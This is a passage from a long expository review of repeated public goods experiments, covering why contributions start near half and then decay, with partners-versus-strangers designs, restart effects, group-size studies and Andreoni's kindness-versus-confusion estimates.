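# How contributions rise, decay and oscillate in repeated public goods games, and why

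## The public goods game and how to read a contribution path

A public goods game is an experiment about paying for things that everyone can use. Each member of a group receives some money, keeps part of it and puts the rest into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the members, including any who put in nothing. The group earns most when everyone gives everything, but each member earns more by keeping everything. Street lighting and clean air pose the same problem, since people benefit from them without paying. Economists, psychologists, sociologists and biologists have used this and similar games since the 1970s to study how people handle the problem.

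A group's contributions over several rounds form a path. Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* combines data from 237 published games with 17,940 participants. On average, contributions began at 49% of what players had and then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. Simple accounts of human motives have trouble explaining this pattern. Players who care only about money should start at zero, and players who like giving for its own sake have no obvious reason to give less each round. Some experiments also show a sharper fall at the very end, a jump back up when the experimenter restarts the game, or a repeated rise and fall. Researchers have argued over the causes for about four decades.

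### What a token earns

Suppose *n* players each start a round with an endowment of *e* tokens, and player *i* contributes *cᵢ* of them. In the linear version of the game, which most of the experiments use, the player's payoff is

payoff of player *i* = *e* − *cᵢ* + *m* × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ*)

The number *m* is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each member, including the contributor, receives for each token put into the pot. It equals the multiplier divided by the group size. If the experimenter doubles the pot for a group of four, the MPCR is 0.5.

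If one player gives one more token, her own payoff changes by *m* − 1 and the group's total earnings change by *nm* − 1. Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, explain that this is a dilemma when *m* is below 1, so that she loses by giving, and *nm* is above 1, so that the group gains. The MPCR must therefore lie between 1/*n* and 1. Above 1 the conflict disappears, because giving everything is then also best for the giver.

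Neither of the two changes depends on what anybody else contributes. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant choice, meaning that it earns the player the most whatever the others do. Since every token given loses the player the same amount, a player who wants only money should give none, and one who wants only to maximise the group's earnings should give them all. Middling contributions are very common, but they fit neither aim.

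All this assumes that the game is linear. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of the early experiments, treats the linear game as one case in a large family that also includes games where the public good is provided only if contributions reach a threshold. In those games a single player's token can decide whether the good is provided, so the argument for contributing zero no longer holds.

The parameters of a well-known experiment by Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, make a convenient example. Five players have 50 tokens each. A token kept earns its owner one cent, and a token given earns half a cent for every member of the group, so the MPCR is 0.5 and the group as a whole gets 2.5 cents. One player's earnings in cents, at the extremes, are:

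| | The other four give nothing | The other four give everything |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps all 50 tokens | 50 | 150 |
| She gives all 50 tokens | 25 | 125 |

In either column, giving costs her 25 cents. If all five players keep their money for this reason, they earn 50 cents each, instead of the 125 they would each earn if everyone gave. A free rider is a player who contributes nothing, or close to nothing, whatever the others do. A lone free rider earns 150 cents, while the four contributors earn 100 each. A lone contributor earns 25 cents, while the others earn 75 each, made up of the 50 they kept and 25 from her contribution.

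Players may not see any of this. Andreoni (1988), in *Subjects' Instructions*, called the two accounts an "Individual Exchange" and a "Group Exchange", worked through several examples and supplied a table of returns. He did not tell players that keeping a token always pays more, so they had to compare the one cent with the half cent themselves. After each round they learned the group's total contribution and their own earnings. Someone who gave everything in a generous group would read "125 cents" on her slip, well above the 50 she began with, and would have to work out that keeping everything would have earned her 150.

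### Games with a known last round

Standard theory predicts that players who know how many rounds a game will last won't cooperate, even though repetition gives them a reason to care about the future. The argument uses backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round to the first. In round ten of ten, players have no future rounds to consider, so they treat it as a one-shot game and give zero. In round nine, they can foresee this and know that nothing they do will change it, so they give zero again. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round. Andreoni cites a proof by the economist James Friedman that the only equilibrium is for everyone to give zero in every round.

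Backward induction requires stronger assumptions about the players than dominance does. In a single round, giving nothing earns a player the most whatever the other four do. Over several rounds, that is no longer true. Suppose the other four would each give all 50 tokens next round if, and only if, our player gives her 50 now. Her gift costs her 25 cents and brings her 100. Backward induction rules out such bargains by assuming that every player will maximise money in the last round, that everyone expects everyone else to do so, and so on. If players have some doubt about one another, a purely selfish player may earn more by giving in the early rounds and stopping near the end.

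Players must also know when the game ends, because the reasoning starts from the last round. Some experimenters withhold the number of rounds for this reason. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, did so in a ten-round game with villagers in Honduras. Players can still guess that a session will end soon, but they cannot all count back from the same round.

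### Partners and Strangers

Repetition also creates a problem for the experimenter. People may need to play a game several times before they understand it. But if they play with the same group each time, they can also try to influence one another, and the experimenter can't tell whether contributions are changing because of learning or because of these attempts at influence.

Andreoni addressed this by running two versions of the game side by side. Partners stay in the same group every round. Strangers get the same practice, but a computer regroups them at random after each round, so a Stranger who gives generously cannot expect to play with the same people next time. "Every game for a Stranger is, after all, an end-game," Andreoni wrote. In principle, then, both Partners and Strangers can change their behaviour as they learn, but only Partners have a reason to build a reputation.

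The separation is imperfect. Andreoni told his Strangers that the chance of sharing a group with any other participant more than once was very small. With twenty people in the room, this cannot have been right. Each Stranger had four groupmates in each of ten rounds, so nineteen other people had to fill forty places, and under random regrouping any given pair had roughly a two-in-three chance of meeting at least twice. The Strangers could not recognise each other and saw only group totals, so they could do little with a second meeting. Andreoni conceded that a player's choices might eventually affect that same player, but thought this too unpredictable to matter. That seems fair for deliberate strategy, but it is less reassuring if people respond to the general level of giving around them, because in a small room each player helps to set that level.

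### Features of a path

The starting level is what players contribute before they have seen any result, so learning from play cannot explain it. It comes either from the habits and expectations players bring to the game or from what they decide while reading the instructions.

The slope is the change from round to round after that, and experimenters call a gradual decline in the average "decay". The figures from Burton-Chellew and West imply that the average contribution in a typical ten-round game would fall from 49% to about 27%. That is still well above zero, so a good explanation of decay has to cover why contributions fall slowly as well as why they fall.

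An end drop is an extra fall in contributions in the last round or rounds of a game whose length the players know. If a group's contributions are already falling by three points a round, they will fall by about three more in the last round for the same reason as before. Only a fall clearly steeper than the earlier slope is evidence that the ending itself is a cause.

For a restart effect, the experimenter lets the game finish and then announces, unexpectedly, that the players will begin another. If contributions had fallen only because people found out that giving loses money, they would still know this a minute later and should carry on giving little. A jump back towards the original level is evidence that something else was at work, at least in part. (Andreoni added a surprise restart to his second session with exactly this test in mind.)

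Oscillation, meaning repeated rises and falls, is the hardest of these to establish because random contributions also go up and down. Telling a cycle from noise requires some regularity, such as low contributions that reliably lead to a recovery, which reliably leads to another fall. Averaging can also hide cycles. If one player alternates between 50 and 0 tokens while another alternates between 0 and 50, their average is 25 in every round.

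### The average and the individual

A decline in the average can mislead in a similar way. Here are the contributions of five invented players over six rounds:

| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
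| **Average** | **50** | **40** | **30** | **20** | **10** | **0** |

The average falls by ten tokens a round, though no player ever cuts a contribution by ten tokens. Each player gives everything until some round and nothing from then on. The bottom row would be the same if all five players cut their contributions by ten tokens every round, but we would then need to explain why people adjust gradually rather than what makes each of them quit.

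Psychologists have faced the same problem. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn to sort things into categories, recounts Estes's early warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. If learners each discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the group's mean curve will still rise gradually.

Real players also follow paths like those in the table. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collected the individual paths of 2,938 participants and sorted them by shape. They compared paths using dynamic time warping, which can stretch either path in time before measuring the distance between them. The usual round-by-round comparison would put players A and E far apart, because their contributions differ in four of the six rounds. Dynamic time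 warping can match A's single round of full giving to all five of E's, and E's single zero to all five of A's, which reduces the distance between them to zero. The researchers applied it to each player's own contributions together with the average contribution of that player's groupmates.

In the ten-round games, this brought out a cluster of players who began near full contribution and then, at any point in the game, dropped abruptly to persistent free riding. The round-by-round comparison had split these players into several clusters according to when they dropped. Another cluster declined gradually, with complete withdrawal mostly towards the end. So both patterns that could produce a smooth average decline seem to occur among the players. The sorting is loose, though, as the six clusters account for only 29.5% of the variation among paths, and about a quarter of the players are closer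 to some other cluster than to their own.

Hausladen and colleagues also report a group they call Switchers, 21.4% of all participants, who repeatedly switch between high and low contributions. In their fitted model, players can change between a cooperative and a defecting intention from one round to the next, and Switchers did so nearly half the time. The researchers interpret this as active experimentation. It may be, but a player choosing at random would look much the same, and Switchers reacted only weakly to their groupmates' contributions, so it is doubtful that they count as oscillating in the sense above. They made up 41% of players in seven-round games and none in thirty-round games, which might mean that people settle down with time. However, the seven-round games all came from one study with groups of ten to a hundred, so the games differed in more than length.

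In the Honduran villages, the mean contribution hides a split between high and low contributors. Papamichalis and colleagues had 2,591 adults play in fixed groups of five, with 12 lempiras each per round and a pot that doubled, for an MPCR of 0.4. Over ten rounds the mean contribution fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, a fairly mild decay. Over the same rounds, the number of people giving less than 6 rose from 1,064 to 1,341, while the number giving all 12 hardly changed. From the fourth round on, the distribution of contributions had two humps, one low and one high. Players tended to stay where they were, and those who moved went down more often than up. The researchers chose the dividing line of 6 lempiras themselves, and many villagers gave amounts close to it. Even so, the final mean falls almost exactly between the two humps, so it is a poor description of both the villagers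 who kept giving and those who had largely stopped.

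## 1979 to 1994: Experiments establish that contributions decay

In the 1970s most economists expected people to free ride on public goods, but they relied more on theory and everyday examples than on tests. *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) reports twelve experiments on the question. Marwell and Ames, both sociologists, distinguished a weak claim, that groups will provide less of a public good than would be best for them, from a strong one, that groups will provide virtually none. To check that they had understood the economics, they described one of the experiments to a panel of prominent experts. Four of the six who made a prediction said that theory implied no contributions. The experts guessed that people would actually contribute about 20% of their tokens on average.

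In the basic version, Marwell and Ames telephoned 32 high-school students in Madison, Wisconsin, and gave each of them 225 tokens to divide once between themselves and a group. Students earned one cent for each token they kept. Each token they gave earned about 2.2 cents for the whole group, which supposedly had eighty members, so the giver's own share was less than three hundredths of a cent. The students still gave 42% of their tokens.

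Most variations on this experiment made little difference. People who had played before gave 47%, and people who could revise their decisions after hearing what others had done gave between 46% and 50%. When the stakes were five times higher, people gave about a third. First-semester graduate students in economics gave 20%, which was the closest to the experts' forecast.

Ledyard found a flaw in Marwell and Ames's payoffs, which rose in steps of 2,000 tokens. A token that carried the group over a step earned its giver 55 cents, so giving could occasionally pay. But this could justify giving at most 54 tokens, and students in the first two experiments gave 113 on average. A more serious limitation was that everyone made the decision only once or twice. Marwell and Ames expected economists to object that people need to experience the risks and payoffs repeatedly before their behaviour settles.

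### What repetition changed

Economists objected, and some ran the game again over several rounds, as Isaac, McCue and Plott (1982) did in *Public Goods Provision in an Experimental Environment*. By Ledyard's account, most groups had ten members, and nobody knew which round would be the last. Players paid for units of a public good at $1.30 each. Half of them got 44 cents from the first unit and the other half about 28 cents, with each further unit worth a little less. The group would have earned the most by buying 23 or 24 units, but each player earned the most by paying nothing.

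In the first round the groups bought 8.8 units on average, or about 38% of the best amount. By the fifth round the average had fallen to 2.1 units, and payoffs had fallen from half of the maximum possible to 9%. The results were close to Marwell and Ames's in the first round but much closer to the economists' prediction by the fifth.

Kim and Walker (1984) saw contributions fall even faster. Ledyard gives two figures for their first round, 41% and 68%, but by the third round the players were securing only 11% of the possible payoff. Kim and Walker then raised the MPCR from 0.02 to 0.05, and later to 0.07, and contributions rose significantly both times. Even at the highest of these returns, a player who gave a dollar got back seven cents of it. (There were five players, whom the experimenters tried to convince that they belonged to a group of a hundred. Ledyard disapproved of this way of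 saving money.)

These experiments differed from Marwell and Ames's in more than repetition, so Ledyard checked whether the economists had made giving less rewarding, and found that they had not. In the experiment by Isaac and colleagues, a player could get back up to 34 cents of a contributed dollar, compared with under three cents in Marwell and Ames's. The figure was about 16 cents in a one-shot experiment by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues, where 31% of players contributed. Repetition is therefore the most likely reason for the low contributions in later rounds.

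### The return on a token and the size of the group

Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984) made a more systematic attempt to reconcile the results. They seated students at the University of Arizona at computer terminals in groups of four or ten, and told them that they would play exactly ten rounds. The MPCR was either 0.3 or 0.75. Ledyard reports the percentage of tokens contributed in each round:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
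|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCR 0.3 | 43 | 35 | 28 | 32 | 26 | 25 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| MPCR 0.75 | 60 | 59 | 60 | 63 | 67 | 51 | 61 | 53 | 52 | 57 |

At the lower return, contributions fell by more than half. At the higher return, they started higher and hardly fell, so playing ten rounds is not enough alone to make people stop giving. The difference in cost may explain this, since a player lost 70 cents for each dollar given at the lower return and 25 cents at the higher. Contributions in individual groups varied widely around these averages, from 0% in one round to 83% in another.

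Group size is harder to study, because changing it also changes something else. If the MPCR stays at 0.3, a token is worth 1.2 tokens to a group of four and 3 tokens to a group of ten. An experimenter who wants to keep the value to the group at 3 has to lower the MPCR from 0.75 to 0.3 as the group grows. Isaac, Walker and Thomas therefore ran all four combinations. The average contributions were:

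| | Groups of four | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| MPCR 0.3 | 19% (a token is worth 1.2 to the group) | 33% (worth 3) |
| MPCR 0.75 | 57% (worth 3) | 59% (worth 7.5) |

In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) compared groups of four and ten at a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of either 0.3 or 0.75. Larger groups gave less when the larger size came with a lower MPCR, as it does when a public good becomes crowded. Groups of four with the high MPCR gave 57% of their tokens and groups of ten with the low one gave 33%, although a token was worth 3 to the group in both cases, so players cared a good deal about what giving cost them personally. At an MPCR of 0.3, the larger groups gave more than the smaller ones, the reverse of what most economists expected, but Isaac and Walker found no statistical support for an effect of numbers alone.

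### Groups of forty and a hundred

Critics suspected that free riding would take over in groups much larger than ten. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 new experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Paying a hundred people at a time would have been expensive, so most of the experiments offered up to three points of course credit instead of cash. They also let each round last several days so that the students didn't all need a computer at once.

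At an MPCR of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10, and at 0.75 group size made no discernible difference. In the large groups, contributions no longer depended on which of the two MPCRs players faced. In three other sessions, groups of 40 played for cash, at a cost of over $900 per session, and contributed even more.

In the course-credit experiments, the computer entered a contribution of zero for any student who failed to log on. In the groups of 100, these zeros made up 35% to 45% of decisions in the later rounds, while the average contribution was between 30% and 40%. The students who did log on must therefore have given around half of their tokens or more. In the groups of four with the low MPCR, up to 60% of players were missing in later rounds, so absence caused some of the measured decay. But it can't have been the main cause of decay in general, because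 small groups that played for cash in a single sitting followed very similar paths and differed significantly in only one of forty round-by-round comparisons.

Isaac and colleagues suggest that people keep giving if they can hope to end up better off than if everyone gave nothing. Suppose a player gives *x* tokens. This costs her (1 − *m*)*x*, where *m* is the MPCR, and each token from somebody else brings her *m*. To break even, she needs the other *n* − 1 players to give on average

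*x*(1 − *m*) / [*m*(*n* − 1)]

With an MPCR of 0.3, a player in a group of four breaks even only if each of the others gives at least 0.78 tokens for every token she gives. This figure falls to 0.26 in a group of ten, 0.06 in a group of forty and 0.02 in a group of a hundred. With an MPCR of 0.75, it is only 0.11 even in a group of four. So a player needs a lot from each of the others only when the group is small and the return is low, and contributions were lowest under these conditions.

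To test the idea, the researchers lowered the MPCR to 0.03 in groups of forty, which raised the figure to 0.83. Contributions decayed much as they had in the small groups with an MPCR of 0.3. This is decent evidence for the idea, but it doesn't explain why many players gave something in the last round, when they had no future contributions to hope for. The researchers thought that a sense of fairness or the pleasure of giving might explain those gifts.

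### Rounds played and rounds remaining

Most of these games lasted ten rounds, so a player in round nine had eight rounds of experience and, if she knew the length, knew that only one round would follow. Her experience or the approaching end could explain why she gave less than at the start. Isaac and colleagues separated the two explanations by running longer games for cash, with groups of ten and an MPCR of 0.3. They also handed out a sheet showing which choices would earn an individual, and the group, the most and the least.

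In two games of 40 rounds, average contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8%. In one game of 60 rounds, they fell from 51% to 19.2%. The decline averaged about 1.3 percentage points a round in the 40-round games and half a point in the 60-round game, compared with nearly three points in the low-return games of Isaac, Walker and Thomas. Contributions at the same round number were lower in the shorter games, both around rounds 8 to 10 and around rounds 35 to 40, which suggests that decay depended on more than how many rounds people had played.

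The share of the game remaining predicts contributions better than the number of rounds played, but not exactly. If only that share mattered, contributions in the 60-round game should have ended about as low as in the 40-round games, but they ended nearly three times as high. There were only three long games, and their players were experienced. Those in the 40-round games had already played ten-round games, and those in the 60-round game had already played in the 40-round games. Zelmer's later review of many experiments links experience with lower contributions, so experience probably doesn't explain why contributions decayed most slowly in the longest game. But people who return for another session may be unusual in other ways.

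The players in the 60-round game had recently seen contributions fall to about 7%, yet they contributed 51% at the start of the new game. This is hard to reconcile with the view that contributions decay because people permanently learn that giving loses money.

Individual players' contributions in the 60-round game did not decline smoothly. Isaac and colleagues show three examples. One player gave gradually less, with occasional jumps, another gave little apart from some jumps, and the third swung strongly between high and low contributions. Experimenters called these jumps "pulsing" and guessed that players were trying to encourage others to contribute. According to Ledyard, nobody had isolated pulsing and studied it systematically. It may have been an early observation of oscillation, but nobody had shown any regularity in it.

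### The state of knowledge in the mid-1990s

Ledyard called decay "indisputable" in games where giving nothing is the dominant choice, but added that its explanation "remains to be found." He cited ten papers that reported significant declines in games without a threshold. He thought only the MPCR and communication between players had strong, well-documented effects on the level of contributions. He was less confident about almost every other influence, including experience.

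Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, later analysed 27 studies together, covering 711 groups. Players contributed significantly more on average when the MPCR was higher, when they could communicate, when they stayed in the same group, when the instructions framed giving positively, and when they were children. They contributed less when endowments were unequal, when they were experienced, and when the experimenter asked them beforehand what they expected others to do. Zelmer analysed average contributions over a whole session, so her results don't show how quickly contributions fall. The larger collection by Burton-Chellew and West is more useful for that.

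### Where decay stops, and where it does not appear

Contributions seldom reach zero. Ledyard doubted that even the most determined experimenter could push them much below 10%, and they were still nearly 7% after 40 rounds with full information about the payoffs.

Contributions also decay when players don't know which round will be the last. In the 1982 experiment by Isaac and colleagues and in Kim and Walker's experiment, players did not know when the game would end, and their contributions still fell within a few rounds. They could not reason backward from a fixed ending, so theories about the last round can't explain all of the decay, though they may help explain the drop at the end.

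In some groups, contributions hardly decay. Saijo and Yamaguchi (1992), whose experiment Ledyard describes, ran groups of seven with an MPCR of either 0.7 or about 1.4. They gave some players the usual brief payoff table and others a detailed one, which listed their earnings for every combination of their own contribution and the others' total. At an MPCR of 0.7, players with the brief table gave 34% on average, and their contributions declined. Players with the detailed table gave about 20% and showed no particular decline. Perhaps some of the generosity that fades in other experiments comes from people who have not yet worked out the payoffs. When Isaac and Walker let groups discuss the game, contributions averaged more than 80%, and Ledyard thought that repetition seemed to raise contributions in this setting.

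Young children reverse the usual pattern. For *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments* (2000), Harbaugh and Krause recruited children, mostly aged 6 to 12, from after-school and summer programmes in Albuquerque. The children played in groups of six, with an MPCR of one third or two thirds. Each child received five poker chips a round, worth about ten cents apiece at a store stocked with fancy pencils, toy aeroplanes and small stuffed animals. The children typically doubled or tripled their disposable income for the week, so they had a reason to care about their earnings.

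In the sessions with ten rounds announced in advance, the average contribution rose from 2.1 chips to 3.2 by the fifth round and was still 3.0 at the end. The proportion of children who gave all five chips rose from 16% to 44%. But in the researchers' statistical model, contributions rose with repetition among the younger children and fell among those older than about eleven and a half.

The younger children may have been better than adults at sustaining cooperation, or they may not have understood the game. To find out which, Harbaugh and Krause gave some of the children a simpler task afterwards, dividing chips between themselves and an anonymous partner. Among the 28 children who made reasonably consistent choices, those who shared more with the partner had also given more in the first round of the public goods game. The link with the last round was statistically weaker. Harbaugh and Krause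 think that many of the children grew more confused as the game went on, perhaps because they mistook their contributions for investments that paid well. They also allow that the children may have given to keep cooperation going, and so had no reason to give once the game was over.

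## 1988 to 1997: Do players learn to free ride, or play strategically?

By the late 1980s economists had two main explanations for decay. The learning hypothesis holds that players don't see at first that keeping a token always pays more, and find this out by playing. Some find out sooner than others, so the average falls gradually. The strategic hypothesis holds that players understand the game from the start but give in the early rounds to keep the others giving, and stop as the end approaches. (David Kreps and three fellow economists had shown in 1982 that this can be rational when players have doubts about one another.)

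Both hypotheses predict a decline, so an ordinary ten-round game can't tell them apart. Andreoni tried to separate them by comparing Partners with Strangers and by adding a surprise restart. The predictions differ as follows:

| | Learning alone | Strategy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 9 | Partners and Strangers decline alike | Partners give more than Strangers |
| Round 10 | Partners and Strangers give equally little | Nobody gives anything |
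| After a restart | Contributions stay low | Partners give again, Strangers do not |

The strategic prediction for the restart is the least certain of these. Partners who stop giving in round 10 show one another that they understand the game, which could spoil any attempt to start giving again.

### Andreoni's Partners and Strangers

Andreoni ran the experiment twice with economics students at the University of Michigan, each time with 15 Partners and 20 Strangers, or 70 people in all. They played ten rounds in groups of five, with 50 tokens a round and an MPCR of 0.5. The average contributions in selected rounds, in tokens, were:

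| Round | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 24.1 | 21.5 | 18.4 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 5.8 |
| Strangers | 25.4 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 17.8 | 14.0 | 12.2 |

Partners and Strangers both began at about half of their tokens. Strangers then gave more than Partners in every round, by 4.1 tokens on average, although they had no reason to build a reputation. In the last round, 70% of Partners gave nothing, compared with 42.5% of Strangers.

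This is the reverse of the strategic prediction. It also fits poorly with the learning hypothesis, because Partners and Strangers had the same amount of practice, so Partners would have had to learn much faster, which Andreoni found hard to believe. Nine of the 30 Partners still gave in the last round, 19.4 tokens each on average, and five of these nine had given nothing in some earlier round. Andreoni took this to mean that they understood free riding and gave anyway, though giving nothing in one round is weak evidence of understanding.

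The shape of the paths fits the strategic hypothesis better than their level does. Partners' contributions fell by about 1.3 tokens a round up to round 9 and then by 7.9 tokens in the last round. Strangers' contributions fell by 1.8 tokens in the last round, hardly more than in earlier rounds. This difference is what one would expect if at least some Partners had been contributing with later rounds in mind.

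Andreoni reported that the difference between Partners and Strangers was significant at the 1% level, but his test treated all 700 contributions as independent. Keser and van Winden (1999), in *Conditional Cooperation and Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, point out that a session of Strangers provides only one independent observation, because the computer keeps regrouping the players and one can influence another through a third. By this standard, Andreoni had six independent observations of Partners, one per group, and two of Strangers, one per session.

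### The surprise restart

After the tenth round of the second run, Andreoni told the players that they had finished ahead of schedule and would play another ten rounds under the same rules. Partners stayed in the same groups, and the computer kept regrouping the Strangers. He could not afford all ten extra rounds, so he stopped the game after three.

In round 11 the Partners gave only 0.2 tokens less on average than they had in round 1. Six of the 15 gave the same amount, five gave more and four gave less. In the next two rounds their contributions stayed close to those of rounds 2 and 3. The Strangers' average rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5 at the restart, but by round 13 it had dropped to 5.3.

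Learning about the payoffs could not explain why players returned to their first-round choices. Andreoni concluded that most players understood the incentives from the beginning and that players may have learned very little about free riding.

He suggested other explanations for the decline. Partners might have been trying to establish a norm of giving, and might have tried again at the restart from the highest level they had reached. Or players might respond to disappointment. Suppose players who earn more than they expected repeat their contribution, while players who earn less cut theirs in half. The cuts reduce everybody's earnings from the pot, so those who repeated their contribution are now disappointed and cut theirs too. Contributions keep falling even though nobody has learned anything about the best choice.

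The restart was a good idea, but Andreoni tried it in one session with three groups of Partners. With only three further rounds, he couldn't tell whether their contributions would decay again at the same rate.

Croson (1996), in *Partners and strangers revisited*, ran the closest replication and let the second game last its full ten rounds. She used groups of four with the same MPCR, with 24 Partners and two sessions of 12 Strangers. The restart again had a much larger effect on Partners than on Strangers. But in the first ten rounds, her Partners gave significantly more than her Strangers, the opposite of Andreoni's result. She concluded that strategic play could explain her results but simple learning could not.

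In *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game*, Chaudhuri (2018) tested the restart effect on a larger scale, with 188 students in Auckland and restarts before rounds 11 and 16. Partners formed new groups at each restart, but their contributions still jumped from 22.3% of their tokens to 67.7% at the first restart and from 53.2% to 72.7% at the second. Among Partners whom Chaudhuri also asked to predict the others' contributions, the jumps were smaller, from 25.2% to 38.6% and from 20.2% to 31.1%. All four jumps were statistically significant, but none of the Strangers' were. Players also predicted higher contributions after a restart than before.

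The restart effect seems to be real among Partners, and it doesn't depend on meeting the same people again. Its cause is less settled. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, for example, attributes it to a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

### Thirteen comparisons without a winner

Other researchers compared Partners with Strangers, and Andreoni and Croson later counted the results. Strangers gave more in four comparisons, Partners gave more in five, and four showed no difference. The thirteen comparisons come from only nine papers, and two of those papers account for six comparisons because they repeated an experiment in several countries. The experiments also differed in many details, so the count is only a rough guide.

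Keser and van Winden's comparison deserves more weight than most because they collected many more independent observations. They ran six sessions of Strangers and ten groups of Partners, with 160 people in all, over 25 rounds. Partners gave 4.53 of their ten tokens on average and Strangers gave 1.90. Partners gave more even in the first round, before anyone could learn from play, which suggests that the prospect of a long game with the same people made them more generous. Strangers' contributions declined throughout, while Partners' fluctuated around a fairly high level until they fell near the end.

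Regrouping may also not work as experimenters intend. Ashley, Ball and Eckel (2010), in *Motives for Giving*, reanalysed data from another of Andreoni's experiments with random regrouping. They found that contributions depended strongly on what had happened in earlier rounds, and concluded that regrouping had failed to make the rounds independent. Strangers may have no reason to influence their current group, but what they see there still affects what they contribute in the next one.

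### Paying players by rank

The Partners and Strangers experiments could not show how many contributors knew that giving cost them money. To measure this in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) tried to remove every reason for giving except confusion.

Andreoni had 120 students play ten rounds as Strangers in groups of five, with 60 tokens a round and an MPCR of 0.5. A third played the ordinary game. Another third played the same game, but were paid according to how their earnings in the game ranked within their group, with 95 cents for the top earner in each round and 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents for the others. Giving nothing was still the best choice, because the player who gave least ranked highest. But since the five payments always added up to the same amount, the group could no longer gain by cooperating. If three players gave generously, they would raise the other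 two players' earnings more than their own and take the bottom three places.

Anyone who gave under these rules had probably misunderstood them. But these players also learned their rank after each round, which might have changed their behaviour even without the different payments. Andreoni therefore showed the remaining third their ranks while paying them as in the ordinary game. The percentages of tokens contributed in selected rounds were:

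| Round | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 56.0 | 59.8 | 49.6 | 41.0 | 35.1 | 26.5 | 44.1 |
| Ranks shown, ordinary pay | 45.8 | 45.4 | 25.0 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 22.8 |
| Paid by rank | 32.7 | 20.3 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 12.6 |

Andreoni based his main estimates on the number of people who gave any amount. He counted people who gave when they were paid by rank as confused. More people gave when they saw their ranks but received ordinary pay, and he attributed this increase to kindness. Still more gave in the ordinary game, which could have been due to either kindness or confusion. Averaging over the rounds, he attributed 33% of cooperative choices to confusion and 43% to kindness, and left 23% unclassified. He summarised this as about half kindness and half confusion.

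The division between confusion and kindness is less clear when measured in tokens. Players of the ordinary game gave 44.1% of their tokens. Confusion accounts for 12.6 percentage points of this and kindness for 10.2, leaving 21.3 points, or nearly half of what they gave, unclassified.

Most of the confusion had apparently gone by the middle of the game, but contributions in the ordinary game kept falling. Andreoni estimated that confused players made up 81% of contributors in the first round, 27% in the fifth and 14% in the tenth. When players were paid by rank, contributions fell by 25.8 percentage points from round 1 to round 6 and by only 1.5 points after that. In the ordinary game, they fell by 15 points and then by another 14.5. Andreoni attributed the later decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness", in which players who had worked out the incentives tried to cooperate for a while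 and gave up when others did not respond.

Questionnaire answers support him on the late rounds. After the game, 38 of the 40 players in each condition could identify the choice that earned the most. Yet 22 of the 40 players in the ordinary game had contributed something in the last round. Some may have worked out the answer only when they saw the question, but most probably did not.

Andreoni recognised that paying by rank might confuse people, which would inflate his estimate of confusion. He also counted as confused one man who had started giving all his tokens to "give others a chance". The estimate could also be too low, because a contest for first place may make the advantage of keeping one's tokens easier to see.

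Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, removed social motives in a different way, by having 32 students each play with three computers, whose contributions the students knew in advance and could not influence. These students gave 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in ordinary groups of four, so confusion again seemed to account for about half of all giving. But it seemed to account for all of the decay, since contributions fell further among students playing with computers (from 46% to 14%) than in the ordinary groups (from 62% to 51%).

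If one subtracts the first decline from the second, as Houser and Kurzban's method implies, giving for social reasons rose from 16% of tokens to 37%. Their results agree with the first half of Andreoni's experiment, when confusion fell and kindness grew, but not with the second half. One possible reason is that their ordinary groups, of which there were only five, consisted of Partners and cooperated unusually well, so there was less frustration to observe.

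### Mistakes in both directions

In an ordinary public goods game, a player earns the most by giving nothing, so one who misreads the payoffs or stops paying attention can err only by giving too much. When experimenters average the contributions, they count these mistakes as cooperation.

Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, designed a game in which players could reduce their own earnings by giving too little as well as by giving too much. Each token a player gave paid *V* francs of laboratory money to every member of her group of four, including herself, where *V* was 3, 6, 10 or 15. Each token she kept paid her *r* francs, and the computer drew a new *r* between 1 and 20 for every player in every round. If *V* is 6, a player who draws an *r* of 4 earns more by giving her tokens, and a player who draws 15 earns more by keeping them. Players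 knew their own draws but not the others'.

Some people may enjoy the act of giving, a feeling that economists call "warm glow". If giving a token is worth an extra *W* francs to a player, she should give whenever

*V* + *W* > *r*

A player who cares only about money has a *W* of zero and switches from giving to keeping when *r* passes *V*. A player with some warm glow switches at a higher *r*. Palfrey and Prisbrey could estimate where a player switched from her choices at many values of *r*. They counted choices on the wrong side of her switching point as errors.

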